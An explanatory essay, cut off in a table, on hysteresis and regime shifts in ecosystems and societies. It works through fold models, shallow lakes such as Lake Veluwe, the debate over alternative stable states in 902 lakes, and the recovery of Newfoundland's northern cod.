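# Hysteresis and regime shifts: when removing the pressure does not restore the prior state

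## What it means for a change not to reverse

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, as phosphorus built up in Lake Veluwe, a shallow lake in the Netherlands, the lake lost its underwater meadows of charophytes (plant-like algae that help to keep water clear) and turned murky. The inflow of phosphorus later fell gradually, but the meadows did not come back until the 1990s, and by then the phosphorus concentration was well below the level at which they had vanished. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) uses the lake as an example of hysteresis. A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its history, so that the old state returns only after the pressure on the system falls below the level that caused the shift. Pressure here means any outside influence that pushes a system away from its earlier state, such as phosphorus, fishing or financial incentives.

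Pressure can also wear down social conditions such as generalized trust and civic capacity. Generalized trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Civic capacity is a population's ability to organise, deliberate and act together on shared problems. Both are hard to measure, which leaves them exposed to proxy optimization, a sustained effort to raise a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they care about. This effort can harm the unmeasured good. For example, teachers whose school receives money for higher test scores may drill pupils on past papers and drop lessons that the tests do not cover.

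If proxy optimization lowers trust or civic capacity and then stops, the trust or capacity might recover at once, over decades, or only after people reverse more than the original cause. Which of these happens matters to anyone who plans to correct mistakes after they occur, including people who expect to correct any drift that AI causes in a society.

### Three ways to respond to pressure

Ecologists usually graph the problem with the pressure on the horizontal axis and the state the system settles into on the vertical axis. Scheffer and colleagues distinguish three shapes. The simplest is a smooth slope, where each increase in pressure makes the state a little worse and each decrease makes it a little better.

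The slope can also be steep, so that the system hardly responds over a wide range of pressure and changes a great deal within a narrow one. Each level of pressure still has only one settled state, so returning to an earlier pressure restores the earlier state, even though an observer might well assume the collapse was permanent.

A folded curve bends back on itself, roughly in the shape of an S. Over a middle range of pressure, the system has two alternative stable states, meaning it can persist in either of two conditions under the same pressure. It leaves its earlier state when pressure rises to the tipping threshold and goes back when pressure falls to the return threshold, which is lower. Suppose the tipping threshold is 10 and the return threshold is 4. At a pressure of 7, the system may be in either state, depending on its history. If the pressure rises to 11, the system tips. Cutting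 the pressure to 9 or even 5 then produces no visible recovery, but cutting it to 3 restores the earlier state.

All three shapes can produce a regime shift, a large and lasting change in how a system works, whether or not it is reversible. The size or speed of a collapse therefore does little to distinguish a steep curve from a folded one. Knowing the type of system is not enough either, because shallow lakes can have a pronounced fold in their response to nutrients, while deeper lakes may have none.

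A system that follows the folded curve also looks healthy almost until it tips. Scheffer and colleagues illustrate this with a ball in a landscape of valleys, where the ball is the state of the system and each valley is a stable state. Rising pressure shrinks the ball's valley but hardly moves the ball. Once the valley is small, a storm or an outbreak of disease can knock the ball over the ridge into the next valley, where it stays after the disturbance has passed.

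### Why a strong feedback folds the curve

A feedback is a process by which a change in the system strengthens or weakens that same change. Underwater plants clear the water and clear water lets light reach the plants, so a loss of plants tends to cause further loss. Whether this folds the curve depends on how strong the effect is. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, a review from 2026, measure the strength by the loop gain *g*, which is the amount of further change that one unit of change produces after one trip round the loop:

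Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

With a gain of 0.5, one unit of change brings half a unit more, then a quarter, and the total settles at two units. With a gain of 0.9, it settles at ten. Feedback with a gain below 1 amplifies the effect of the pressure and makes the curve steeper, but the amplified part dwindles when the pressure ends. Above a gain of 1, each round is larger than the one before, and the change continues without further pressure. Abrams and colleagues compare this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, where the sound grows into a squeal that lasts until someone intervenes.

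Feedback cannot grow forever. A lake, for example, cannot lose more plants than it has. In a system with a fold, the gain exceeds 1 somewhere in the middle of the range and drops below 1 towards both ends. Small departures grow in the middle, so the system cannot settle there, but they die away near either end, where it can. The system therefore has two stable states under the same pressure, with an unstable range between them.

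After the system has tipped, the feedback helps to hold it in its new state. Murky water keeps plants from growing back, whatever first made it murky. The pressure must therefore fall far enough to offset the feedback as well as its own earlier effect, which is why the return threshold lies below the tipping threshold.

A minimal model from Scheffer and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. An unwanted property, such as the murkiness of a lake, grows with an outside input, decays at a steady rate, and also renews itself through an internal process that switches on around a certain level. The model can have two stable states only if the internal process, at its steepest point, rises faster than the decay, so identifying a feedback is not enough to establish them. In *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, Scheffer and Carpenter warn against inferring alternative stable states from verbal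 reasoning about loops. The warning is especially relevant to social questions, where it is easy to tell a plausible story in which distrust breeds more distrust. Such a story makes it likely that the gain is above zero, but gives no reason to think it is above 1.

### Slow recovery and permanent loss

Some things return slowly with no fold at all. A slow-recovering stock is a quantity that does come back once the pressure is gone, but much more slowly than it was lost. The simplest description is

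dS/dt = (S* − S) / T

where S is the present level of the stock, S* is its normal level in the absence of the pressure, and T is the recovery time. The equation makes the speed of recovery proportional to the remaining gap, so the stock climbs quickly at first and then ever more slowly. After *t* years a fraction e^(−t/T) of the original gap remains.

With a recovery time of 20 years, the stock closes 1 − 1/e of the gap, or about 63 per cent, in 20 years, and 90 per cent in 20 × ln 10 years, or about 46. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of people who trust strangers has fallen from 60 per cent to 30 and that the cause then disappears. The share would be about 37 per cent after five years, 49 after twenty and 57 after forty-six. This example has no second stable state, and once the pressure ends, recovery requires only time. Yet a researcher who returned after five years would find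 less than a quarter of the gap closed and could easily report that trust was stuck.

A stock that recovers slowly can even trace the loop that people take as a sign of hysteresis. Suppose a pressure lowers the stock's normal level from 60 by one point a year for ten years, then eases at the same rate. With a recovery time of 20 years, the stock stands at 59.4 when the pressure is halfway up and at 56.7 when the pressure returns to that same level on the way down. Scheffer and Carpenter note that some pattern of this kind always appears unless the system responds much faster than the pressure changes. Holding the pressure at the halfway mark and waiting can distinguish the two cases. A slowly recovering stock will drift to 55 from either side, while a system with a fold can stay in either of two states indefinitely.

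Researchers can also make the opposite error and mistake a passing change for a new stable state. After managers temporarily reduced the fish in Lake Zwemlust, another Dutch lake, the water stayed clear and full of plants for six years before the lake began to return to its murky state. Researchers who stopped in the fifth year would have had good grounds to report a new stable state. Scheffer and Carpenter describe a related problem in communities of marine animals that settle on hard surfaces, where one generation can keep others out for a long time until it dies of old age. They would not count this as an alternative stable state unless the new community can renew itself over further generations. The same caution seems right for attitudes that one generation of people holds and the next may not.

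Permanent loss is different from both slow recovery and hysteresis. After the last member of a species dies, neither waiting nor reducing the pressure brings the species back, because nothing remains from which it could regrow. A system that has crossed a fold can still return to its old state if it is pushed hard enough. The distinction can blur in practice. If the return threshold lies below zero, even removing the pressure completely leaves the system where it is, and only direct action on its state will restore it. Abrams and colleagues therefore treat persistence as a matter of degree. They class extinctions and the collapse of ice sheets as effectively irreversible, and murky lakes and dependence on fossil fuels as difficult to reverse in practice because of the cost. They regard some social changes as fairly easy to undo, such as the spread of a communication platform, which users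 can leave if they coordinate.

Whether a change counts as irreversible can also depend on what the system includes. Some climate scientists doubt that Arctic summer sea ice has a tipping point, since it appears to lack hysteresis. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, reply that the loss is still irreversible if the system includes the species and human cultures that depend on the ice. The ice could refreeze without restoring those species or cultures.

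### Four questions for any case

The bare observation that something failed to recover fits hysteresis, slow recovery and permanent loss equally well. It also fits some duller explanations, such as a pressure that never went away. Four questions help to separate them:

1. Was the pressure really removed?
2. Was it the cause?
3. How long did observers wait?
4. Does the old state return only when the pressure falls below the level that caused the shift?

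A pressure can appear to have gone when it has only changed form. In the theory of alternative stable states, the pressure either comes from outside the system, like phosphorus flowing into a lake, or changes so slowly that it can be treated as external. Rocha and colleagues point out that researchers often have data only on something inside the system, such as the concentration of phosphorus in the water, which the lake's own feedbacks also affect. The equivalent mistake in a social system is to assume that repealing a rule ends the incentive. An employer may scrap a bonus but still promote people based on the figures it used to reward.

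Causes are easy to misidentify because a sudden change draws attention to whatever happened just before it. In the Caribbean, for example, a hurricane badly damaged the reefs in 1981, but corals began to recolonise the open areas because sea urchins were grazing the algae. In the following years a disease killed most of the urchins, and the reefs became overgrown. The disease was the conspicuous event, but long and intensive fishing had already removed the fish that ate the algae, and nutrients washed off the land had probably helped the algae to grow. If the disease had vanished and the reefs had stayed overgrown, this would have shown very little about hysteresis, since the fishing and the nutrients would still have been there. A jump in the data may also reflect a jump in some other condition that nobody recorded. A system that follows such a condition smoothly will stay changed for as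 long as the condition does.

How long to wait before judging that a change has not reversed depends on the recovery time. Conventions vary widely by field. According to Rocha and colleagues, coral scientists expect a change to last at least five years before they call it a regime shift, whereas oceanographers expect decades. If the recovery time is 20 years and yearly figures are as noisy as usual, five years of follow-up can hardly show whether a stock is recovering.

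Whether the old state returns only at a lower pressure is the hardest of the four points to establish and the only one that tests directly for hysteresis. The test requires pushing the system past its tipping threshold, lowering the pressure step by step, and recording the pressure at which the old state returns. Scheffer and Carpenter think that a full loop under slow change comes close to proof. They also accept two other kinds of experiment as evidence: starting the same system from different states to see whether it ends in different places, and disturbing it once to see whether the effect lasts. They think field observations can provide hints but never settle the question. Rocha and colleagues add that the full experiment is impossible or unethical in many real settings. Models cannot replace it because they contain only the processes their makers put in.

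Scheffer and Carpenter suggest that when the evidence is inconclusive, researchers should perhaps reverse the burden of proof by presuming alternative stable states and trying to refute them, because the false belief that a polluted lake or a heavily fished population will recover can do serious harm. They concede that refutation is very difficult, as it requires showing that the system ends up in the same regime from every possible starting point. This is a reasonable argument for caution before doing damage, but a much weaker one for believing that any particular lake or society has a fold, because a hypothesis so difficult to refute would survive almost any data.

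### History of the concept

The word "hysteresis" is older than its use in ecology. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026), a preprint still under peer review, traces it to work on magnetized iron in the 1880s. A magnet's magnetization flips at one external field strength as the field increases and at another as it decreases, which is how magnets store information. In a more familiar example, water can cool below 0 °C before it freezes, but ice melts at 0 °C.

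In ecology the idea goes back to C. S. Holling's *Resilience and stability of ecological systems* (1973), which used small mathematical models to argue that an ecosystem can have several equilibria. Rocha and colleagues recount that this claim was radical at the time because most ecologists believed that nature recovers from a disturbance towards a single predetermined end state. Holling used "resilience" to mean the property that governs how likely an ecosystem is to move from one equilibrium to another. Robert May developed the theory in *Thresholds and breakpoints in ecosystems with a multiplicity of stable states* (1977).

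Evidence for regime shifts came more slowly than the models. The first experimental examples drew strong criticism, and even in 2001 Scheffer and colleagues remarked that such shifts had seemed easier to demonstrate in models than in the real world. Their review covered lakes, coral reefs, woodlands, deserts and oceans. They judged the case strongest where observers had seen repeated shifts, experiments had identified the feedbacks, and a model could plausibly reproduce the data. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's Regime Shifts Database now holds more than 3,500 case studies of over 30 types. A case qualifies if researchers have proposed a clear feedback mechanism, so the database's size indicates how widely the idea has spread rather than how often researchers have demonstrated hysteresis.

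Recent reviews extend the vocabulary to societies but disagree on what it should cover. Abrams and colleagues reserve "tipping point" for changes that combine a self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. By persistence they mean that the system does not go back by itself when the pressure returns to the value at which the system tipped, or even below it. They exclude the spread of smartphones, which had network effects and lock-in but no sharp threshold. Spaiser, Juhola and colleagues (2024), in *Negative social tipping dynamics resulting from and reinforcing Earth system destabilization*, define social tipping in similar terms and say that hysteresis usually makes it difficult to reverse, even after the original drivers have gone. Rocha and colleagues use a broader definition of a regime shift, for which hysteresis is sufficient but not necessary, and would include gradual changes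 that take longer than a human lifetime to reverse. Krueger and colleagues compare eleven cases, from magnets to energy systems, and find that abruptness, hysteresis and irreversibility do not typically occur together. That finding is the best reason to keep the terms separate and to speak of hysteresis only where there is evidence of two thresholds.

Such evidence is scarce for societies. A classic case of social tipping is the departure of white residents from American neighbourhoods between the 1940s and the 1970s, once the share of black residents passed a threshold. Researchers typically describe the change as irreversible because the neighbourhoods rarely changed back. But the threshold varied by city, and government policies enforced segregation at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the persistence came from residents' reactions to one another and how much from pressure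 that never stopped.

The evidence on trust is thinner still. Spaiser and colleagues discuss anomie, the sociologists' term for a breakdown of social norms, trust and ties, but acknowledge that nobody has studied its tipping dynamics directly. They rely instead on research into possible proxies, which has found that mental distress, deviant behaviour and distrust can spread from person to person. Such contagion is a feedback, but it is not enough to establish whether the loop gain exceeds 1, or whether trust would recover at the same level of pressure at which it was lost.

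## Shallow lakes that stayed murky after pollution was cut

Shallow lakes are the best-known evidence for hysteresis in nature, though ecologists still disagree about how good that evidence is. Sewage and farm runoff carried phosphorus and nitrogen into lakes, where algae multiplied and turned clear water green or brown. Governments later cut the inflow, but many lakes stayed murky, which prompted the research. In the Netherlands, a national policy that began in 1980 substantially lowered phosphorus and algae in most lakes, but in many of them the water grew no clearer, as Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues note in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (2007).

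### How a shallow lake stays clear or murky

In a lake less than about three metres deep, plants can grow across most of the bottom, and wind can stir up the mud. Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, describes how the plants keep the water clear. They shield the mud from waves, so less of it rises into the water. They take up nutrients that algae would otherwise use, and may release substances that inhibit algae. They also give water fleas and other small algae-eating animals shelter from fish during the day. Each of these effects lets more light reach the plants.

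Extra nutrients feed algae, which gradually thicken in the water and coat the leaves of underwater plants until the plants die from lack of light. Without the plants, waves stir up the bare mud, and fish eat the grazing animals that used to shelter among the leaves, so fewer are left to eat the algae. Bottom-feeding fish such as bream come to dominate, and as they dig for food they cloud the water further and return nutrients to it. New seedlings get little light and struggle to take root in the constantly disturbed mud.

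Some algae create their own feedback loop. In *On the Dominance of Filamentous Blue-Green Algae in Shallow Lakes*, Scheffer, Rinaldi and Mur (1994) argued that thread-like cyanobacteria, the "blue-green algae" of summer blooms, compete well in shade and cast more shade per unit of phosphorus than other algae. In their model, over a range of phosphorus levels, whichever group is established first can keep the other out. Field data from 103 Dutch lakes fitted part of the argument, since at the same phosphorus level, lakes with a larger share of cyanobacteria had more chlorophyll, the green pigment used to measure the amount of algae.

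Scheffer's simplest account of the two states makes three assumptions: nutrients make the water murkier, plants make it clearer, and plants vanish once the murkiness passes a critical level. Together, these assumptions can produce two thresholds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the murkiness of a lake without plants equals its nutrient level, that plants halve the murkiness, and that plants cannot survive a murkiness above 10. A lake with plants then keeps them until the nutrient level passes 20, but a lake that has lost its plants regains them only when the level falls below 10. Between 10 and 20, the lake can be clear or murky. Deeper water lowers both thresholds, because plants on the bottom then need clearer water to get the same light. In a very deep lake, plants grow only in a narrow margin and have little effect on the rest.

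Phosphorus in the sediment can delay recovery in a different way. During the polluted years, the sediment absorbs a lot of phosphorus. When the inflow of phosphorus falls and its concentration in the water drops, some moves back out of the sediment and keeps feeding the algae. Ecologists call this internal loading. Scheffer observes that it often offsets much of the cut in inflow, so the water responds late.

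### A model of phosphorus that feeds itself

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999) captured this recycling in a single equation. In simplified units it is

dX/dt = a − bX + X²/(1 + X²)

where X is the amount of phosphorus in the water, a is the inflow, and b is the rate at which the water loses phosphorus, for example through the lake's outlet. The last term is the phosphorus that returns from the sediment. It is close to zero when X is small, climbs most steeply when X is a little above 0.5, and then levels off, because the sediment can release only so much at a time. The equation is one form of Scheffer's minimal model of an unwanted property that renews itself, and he notes that ecologists have proposed it for deep lakes too. Plants matter little there, but dense algae may themselves cause the sediment to release more phosphorus.

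The lake settles where gains and losses balance:

a = bX − X²/(1 + X²)

If the loss rate b is small enough, the graph of X against the inflow a folds back on itself, which allows two stable states. The curve turns where b = 2X/(1 + X²)². The right-hand side never exceeds about 0.65, so in a lake with a higher loss rate there is no fold, and X rises and falls with the inflow. At a lower loss rate, the equation has two solutions, which give the tipping and return thresholds.

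| Loss rate b | Inflow at which the lake tips | Inflow at which it returns | Cut needed after tipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 12% |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 | 73% |
| 0.45 | 0.054 | below zero | no cut is enough |

A modest difference in the loss rate can thus determine whether a lake recovers after a small cut or needs a drastic one. The collapse is large in both cases. When the lake tips, X jumps from 0.41 to 1.02 at a loss rate of 0.60, and from 0.31 to 1.44 at 0.52.

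The return threshold reaches zero at a loss rate of 0.5. At lower loss rates, cutting the inflow alone cannot restore the lake. At 0.45, a murky lake with no inflow settles at an X of about 1.60. Someone would have to remove enough phosphorus from the water to bring X below 0.63, after which losses would exceed recycling and X would keep falling. Flushing the lake with cleaner water is another option, because it raises the loss rate. If flushing raised the rate to 0.52, the lake would recover once the inflow fell below 0.020.

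The equation treats the sediment as a supply that never runs out, which is an important weakness. In the lake with no inflow, the water loses about 0.72 units of phosphorus per unit of time, and the sediment returns the same amount indefinitely. Some of the lost phosphorus may settle on the bottom and become available again, but whatever leaves through the outlet is gone. A real lake in this position would eventually exhaust its store, so "no cut is enough" can hold only until then, though that might take a very long time.

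The numbers also don't describe any particular lake. Scheffer thought hysteresis was common in shallow lakes, but he conceded that ecologists were far from having a model detailed enough to predict whether a given lake has two states and under what conditions.

### Lake Veluwe, 1957 to 2003

Lake Veluwe turned murky and later recovered, and the record of both changes is unusually long. The lake formed in 1957, when land reclamation cut it off from a larger lake, and it covers about 30 square kilometres with an average depth of 1.5 metres. At first the bottom was visible everywhere, and charophyte meadows covered up to 60 per cent of the lake. Ibelings and colleagues trace the later changes through more than 30 years of monitoring. Some of the meadows remained in 1969, when the summer average for phosphorus had already passed 0.20 milligrams per litre. They disappeared soon afterwards, and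 by the early 1970s the cyanobacterium *Planktothrix* was blooming all year round.

In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre per year to about 1 and began flushing the lake each winter with low-phosphorus water. The phosphorus concentration and the amount of algae soon fell to about a quarter of their peaks, but the water stayed murky because suspended mud had replaced algae as the main thing blocking light. Charophytes did not reappear until around 1990, when phosphorus had dropped below 0.10 milligrams per litre, less than half the level at which they had vanished.

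Several events helped the lake clear. A run of severe winters in the mid-1980s probably weakened the cyanobacteria, which lost their dominance to a mixture of other algae. Charophytes then recolonised the shallowest areas, and for some years the water was clear above the plant beds but murky in the deeper parts. From 1993 to 1998 commercial fishing removed about 30 kilograms of bream per hectare each year, and the stock fell from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. The plants spread into deeper water, and zebra mussels, which filter algae and other particles from the water, returned in large numbers. By 1996, 17 years after the cut in phosphorus, the whole lake was clear. Dredging and record rainfall clouded it again in 2002, but it cleared the following year, after the dredging ended.

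The gap between 0.20 and 0.10 could reflect separate tipping and return thresholds, or only a slow response. The patchwork of the early 1990s is better evidence for separate thresholds. Clear and murky water persisted side by side in the same lake with a sharp boundary between them, and after a storm the water above the plants soon cleared again, as one would expect if the plants were maintaining their own conditions. But the plants were growing in the shallowest places, where they can tolerate murkier water, so the two patches were not under quite the same conditions.

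Nitrogen may also have held the plants back. It stayed above 2 milligrams per litre in most of the years when the plants were returning, and a survey of Danish lakes had found dense plants only below that level. The charophytes spread fastest in 1996 and 1997, when nitrogen was down to about 1.2 milligrams per litre. Ibelings and colleagues could not determine how much nitrogen had contributed. If it did hold the plants back, part of the original pressure was still in place long after the phosphorus had gone, and some of the apparent hysteresis was a response to the remaining nitrogen.

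The early data are also less reliable than the later data. Researchers estimated phosphorus for 1967 from a different chemical measurement, and they reconstructed plant cover in the 1960s from counts of the birds that ate the plants. Ibelings and colleagues call the hysteresis clear but accept that field data alone cannot prove what caused it.

### Removing the fish

If a murky lake can also exist in a stable clear state, a single strong intervention should be enough to move it there. Managers usually do this by reducing the number of fish, either by netting or draining out much of the stock or by adding predators such as pike. With fewer small fish, the grazing animals recover and eat the algae, and with fewer bream, the mud settles. Light then reaches the bottom and plants grow. In theory, the plants then keep the water clear even after the fish return. Managers in Europe and the United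 States have carried out several hundred interventions on this basis, according to *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study*, a press statement from the Helmholtz Centre for Environmental Research in Germany.

The method also serves as an experiment because it disturbs the lake once without changing the nutrients. In 1993, Scheffer and colleagues used its dramatic early results to support the idea of two states, but cautioned that the idea would be tested only by whether the water stayed clear for a number of years. Results since then are discouraging. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) summarise long-term monitoring and sediment records and conclude that lakes gradually turn murky again over five to ten years if nutrients stay high.

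Managers of Lake Major in Hungary drained it in 1999–2000 and removed most of the fish. By 2005–06 the water was clear and full of plants, but in 2007 it was murky again. Nutrient levels, water temperature and the number of fish had all risen in the meantime, so the relapse has several possible causes.

How much a relapse counts against the theory depends on the lake's nutrient level. If nutrients are above the tipping threshold, the theory predicts a relapse. If they are below the return threshold, fish removal only speeds up a recovery that was coming anyway. This may be what happened in Lake Veluwe, where the bream fishery began after phosphorus had already fallen. The two accounts disagree only between the thresholds, where a relapse would be strong evidence against a second stable state and a lasting change would be strong evidence for it. Since nobody can say in advance where a given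 lake's thresholds lie, supporters can attribute almost any relapse to excess nutrients. Managers who remove fish without a large cut in nutrients can expect only a few years of clear water.

### The test on 902 lakes

Davidson and colleagues tested the theory on a much larger scale, using 2,986 summer averages from 780 lakes in Denmark and 122 in the north-eastern United States. All the lakes averaged less than three metres deep. They compared chlorophyll with phosphorus and nitrogen concentrations, first in single years and then in averages over up to five years.

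The averaging is what gives the test its power. Weather, fish and grazing animals make the amount of algae vary from year to year, and over several years these variations largely cancel out. A lasting difference between two stable states would not cancel out. The researchers therefore looked for three signs as they added years:

- **The fit of a straight line.** If lakes have one state, nutrients should predict chlorophyll better as the noise averages out. If they have two, the fit should not improve, because no single line can pass through two separate groups of lakes.
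- **The errors around the line.** With one state they should form a single hump. With two, they should increasingly split into a hump above the line and another below it.
- **The spread of chlorophyll values.** Two states should likewise produce two humps here, and the humps should become more distinct over longer periods.

They tested the signs on simulated lakes before real ones. In the simulation with two states, one group of lakes responded more steeply to nutrients and had more algae at every nutrient level, and a third of the data came from lakes that switched between states. The signs correctly distinguished this simulation from one in which all lakes responded the same way.

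The real lakes resembled the simulation with a single state in all three respects. The distributions of the errors and the chlorophyll values each had a single peak, and the fit improved with averaging. Phosphorus accounted for the following shares of the variation in chlorophyll.

| Years averaged | Lakes | Single years from the same lakes | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 902 | 44% | – |
| 2 | 203 | 64% | 72% |
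| 3 | 142 | 68% | 78% |
| 4 | 124 | 63% | 75% |
| 5 | 99 | 70% | 83% |

The share rises from 44 per cent to 83, mostly because the sample changed. In the 99 lakes with long records, the share is already 70 per cent in single years, and averaging adds the other 13 points. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the theory of alternative stable states "does not stand the test of time". They do not dispute the feedbacks, and they accept that plants clear the water for a while, but in their view nutrients have the stronger effect over several years.

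This is the most serious challenge to the standard account, and it should lower confidence that shallow lakes in general have two states. But it is still compatible with hysteresis in at least three places.

Measuring only chlorophyll can miss much of the delay in a lake's recovery. In Lake Veluwe after 1979, algae declined promptly as phosphorus fell, but the water stayed murky with mud and plants did not return at first. A test based on chlorophyll would have made much of this period look like an ordinary response to falling nutrients. It would still have detected part of the shift, because the lake had less chlorophyll per unit of phosphorus once the plants had returned, but the largest delays were in clarity and plant cover.

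Studies that treat phosphorus in the water as the pressure can also miss hysteresis caused by sediment. In the model of Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock, the fold is in the relation between phosphorus inflow and phosphorus in the water, so the same inflow can maintain either a low or a high concentration. Algae could still follow that concentration in a straight line. A near-linear relation between phosphorus and chlorophyll is therefore evidence against the fold that plants are supposed to create, but reveals little about whether sediment creates one.

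The data are also thinnest at intermediate nutrient levels, the only levels at which the theory says two states should exist. Davidson and colleagues give 50 to 200 micrograms of phosphorus per litre as an example of this range. They repeated the analysis for lakes in a restricted range of nutrients and found broadly the same pattern, but only 27 of those lakes had five-year averages. Even among the 99 lakes, most of the evidence comes from comparing lakes with one another rather than following each lake through a rise and fall in pollution to see whether the plants return at the level where they were lost.

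In a conference abstract, Davidson, Sayer and Jeppesen report that sediment records from three lakes show decades of progressive change before the plants disappeared, with no clear sign of a sudden shift. This is evidence against an abrupt collapse in those lakes, but it does not show what would have happened if the nutrients had fallen again.

Nobody appears to have published a formal reply to Davidson and colleagues, and later reviews have not settled the question. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) still treats shallow lakes as the standard example of a fold. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (2026) describes a continuing debate: some researchers attribute the shifts to transient dynamics or outside disturbances, while others point to hysteresis during recovery. Krueger and colleagues present both the linear finding and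 the classical account, and add that some lakes swing regularly between clear and murky, with neither state stable for long. In these lakes, plants clear the water in the short term but also cause nutrients to build up, until phosphorus escapes from the sediment and ends the plants' dominance.

### How often field studies find thresholds

The dispute over lakes is part of a wider doubt about how often researchers have demonstrated thresholds outside models. In *Regime shifts, thresholds and multiple stable states in freshwater ecosystems*, Capon, Lynch and colleagues (2015) reviewed 135 papers on lakes, rivers and wetlands. They searched for titles containing words such as "threshold", "regime shift" and "sudden", so the sample should have favoured the theory. Fifty papers claimed to offer real-world evidence of an abrupt change. Capon and colleagues excluded those that relied on short experiments,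 presented too little data, or compared different places instead of following one place through time. Of the 27 that remained, 19 claimed a change out of proportion to the pressure, 10 described possible hysteresis, and two described an irreversible change.

Only five of those 19 papers followed the system after the pressure had ended. In the others the pressure was still present, so a lasting change is not evidence of hysteresis.

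Capon and colleagues found the most convincing cases among shallow temperate lakes but still thought there was little evidence for two stable states. Clear and murky conditions usually occurred at different nutrient levels, and often neither lasted. On Canada's western Boreal Plain, for example, most of the lakes they describe switched frequently between clear and murky, usually from one year to the next, because harsh winters kept resetting them.

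Plants may also fail to return because managers hold the water level steady. Many water plants need different conditions to sprout than to spread once established, and sprouting often requires a temporary drop in the water level. Without that drop, the plants may stay away however clean the water becomes. A graph of plant abundance against phosphorus would then show the lake stuck in its murky state, even though the plants are absent for a reason unrelated to phosphorus.

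A large meta-analysis by Hillebrand and colleagues (2020), which pooled the results of many earlier studies, provides similar evidence from other ecosystems. Davidson and colleagues summarise it as finding that thresholds were rarely detectable and that ecosystems most commonly changed progressively as the pressure grew. This is good reason not to assume a threshold in a system that nobody has examined closely. Thresholds may still be more common in nature than this result suggests, since noisy or short records can hide them, and a pooled result gives little guidance about an individual lake.

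### Whether stored phosphorus is enough to explain the delay

A lake can stay murky for years after the inflow falls without having two stable states, if the phosphorus in its sediment behaves as a slow-recovering stock. Suppose that a lake loses its plants when its total supply of phosphorus rises above 4 units a year and regains them when the supply falls below 4, so that the two thresholds are the same. At the height of the pollution the inflow is 10. Managers cut it to 3, but the sediment starts to release 4 units a year, and this release fades with a recovery time of ten years. The total supply is then

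3 + 4e^(−t/10)

It is 7 immediately after the cut and 5.4 five years later, and it takes about 14 years to reach 4. The lake would recover in time without further intervention, but anyone who looked only at the inflow could mistake the delay for hysteresis, because the lake had kept its plants when the inflow was just under 4 and now remains bare at 3.

Stored phosphorus is therefore enough to explain delayed recovery in lakes where the concentration in the water stays high and declines slowly. In Lake Veluwe, however, phosphorus in the water dropped soon after the cut, partly because winter flushing replaced the water quickly. Ibelings and colleagues attribute the delay there mainly to loose mud that had accumulated during the polluted years and that wind and bream kept stirring up, rather than to phosphorus released from the sediment.

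That rules out only one slow-changing stock. The loose mud was another, built up over years. Bream are long-lived, and charophytes spread only as they rebuild their reserve of seeds and other propagules in the lake bed. Davidson and colleagues cite delays of 10 to 15 years in how both fish and water plants respond to changes in nutrients, and they note that sediment structure can take decades to change. Several such delays together could plausibly explain why Lake Veluwe took 17 years to clear.

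The role of the bream is the best argument that waiting would not have been enough. Bream kept the mud in suspension, and the murky water kept out the plants that would have held the mud down. The lake improved rapidly after the fishery reduced their numbers. Ibelings and colleagues think it likely that plants would have struggled to reach the deepest parts if the bream had stayed at their earlier density, though they cannot be sure. To test this, the managers would have had to hold phosphorus at its new level and leave the fish alone for perhaps another 20 years, which they had good reason not to do because their task was to clear the lake.

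## Newfoundland's northern cod, 1992 to 2026

Northern cod, the Atlantic cod that live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, are the best-known example of a fish stock that stayed low long after governments cut fishing. According to Sustainable Fisheries UW, a fisheries science website, catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, after European factory trawlers had arrived, and fell to 138,500 tonnes by 1978. The stock partly recovered in the 1980s but collapsed in the early 1990s. In July 1992 the Canadian government imposed a moratorium that put about 30,000 people out of work. The commercial fishery did not reopen until 2024.

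The moratorium reduced fishing, but small inshore fisheries continued in most years. Cod deaths from fishing fell a second time when the government closed an inshore fishery in 2003, so the period of very light fishing began in about 2004 rather than 1992. The stock reached its lowest level in 1995, stayed low for the rest of the decade and grew mainly between 2010 and 2016. Its growth then stalled until 2024.

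### Reading the 2026 assessment

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's latest assessment, *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (July 2026), estimates that the spawning biomass, the total weight of mature fish, was 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of 423,000 to 696,000 tonnes. The department's scientists produced the estimate by fitting a population model to survey catches, landings, the ages of the fish and an index of their main prey. The interval covers uncertainty within the model, but not the chance that the model is wrong.

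The department compares this biomass with two benchmarks, the limit reference point and the upper stock reference. The limit is 40 per cent of B<sub>MSY</sub>, the spawning biomass at which a stock can supply the largest catch year after year, and the upper reference is 80 per cent. A stock below the limit is in the "critical zone", and the department considers that it is suffering serious harm. A stock between the two benchmarks is in the "cautious zone", and one above the upper reference is in the "healthy zone".

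The 2026 biomass is 2.3 times the limit, just inside the healthy zone, which starts at twice the limit. Both the biomass and the limit are estimates, so the interval for the ratio is wide, from 1.4 to 3.7. The department estimates a 70 per cent chance that the stock is in the healthy zone.

Scientists express deaths as mortality rates. A cause of death with rate *m*, acting alone, kills a fraction 1 − e^(−m) of the fish in a year. Fishing mortality has stayed below 0.05 since 2004, so fishing has killed less than 5 per cent of the cod aged five and over each year. Natural mortality, which covers every other cause of death, has averaged 0.47 since 1995, or about 37 per cent a year. It peaked at about 2.5 during the collapse, equivalent to 92 per cent a year.

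| Year | Spawning biomass (thousand tonnes) | Multiple of the limit | Natural mortality | Fishing mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 284 | 1.20 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
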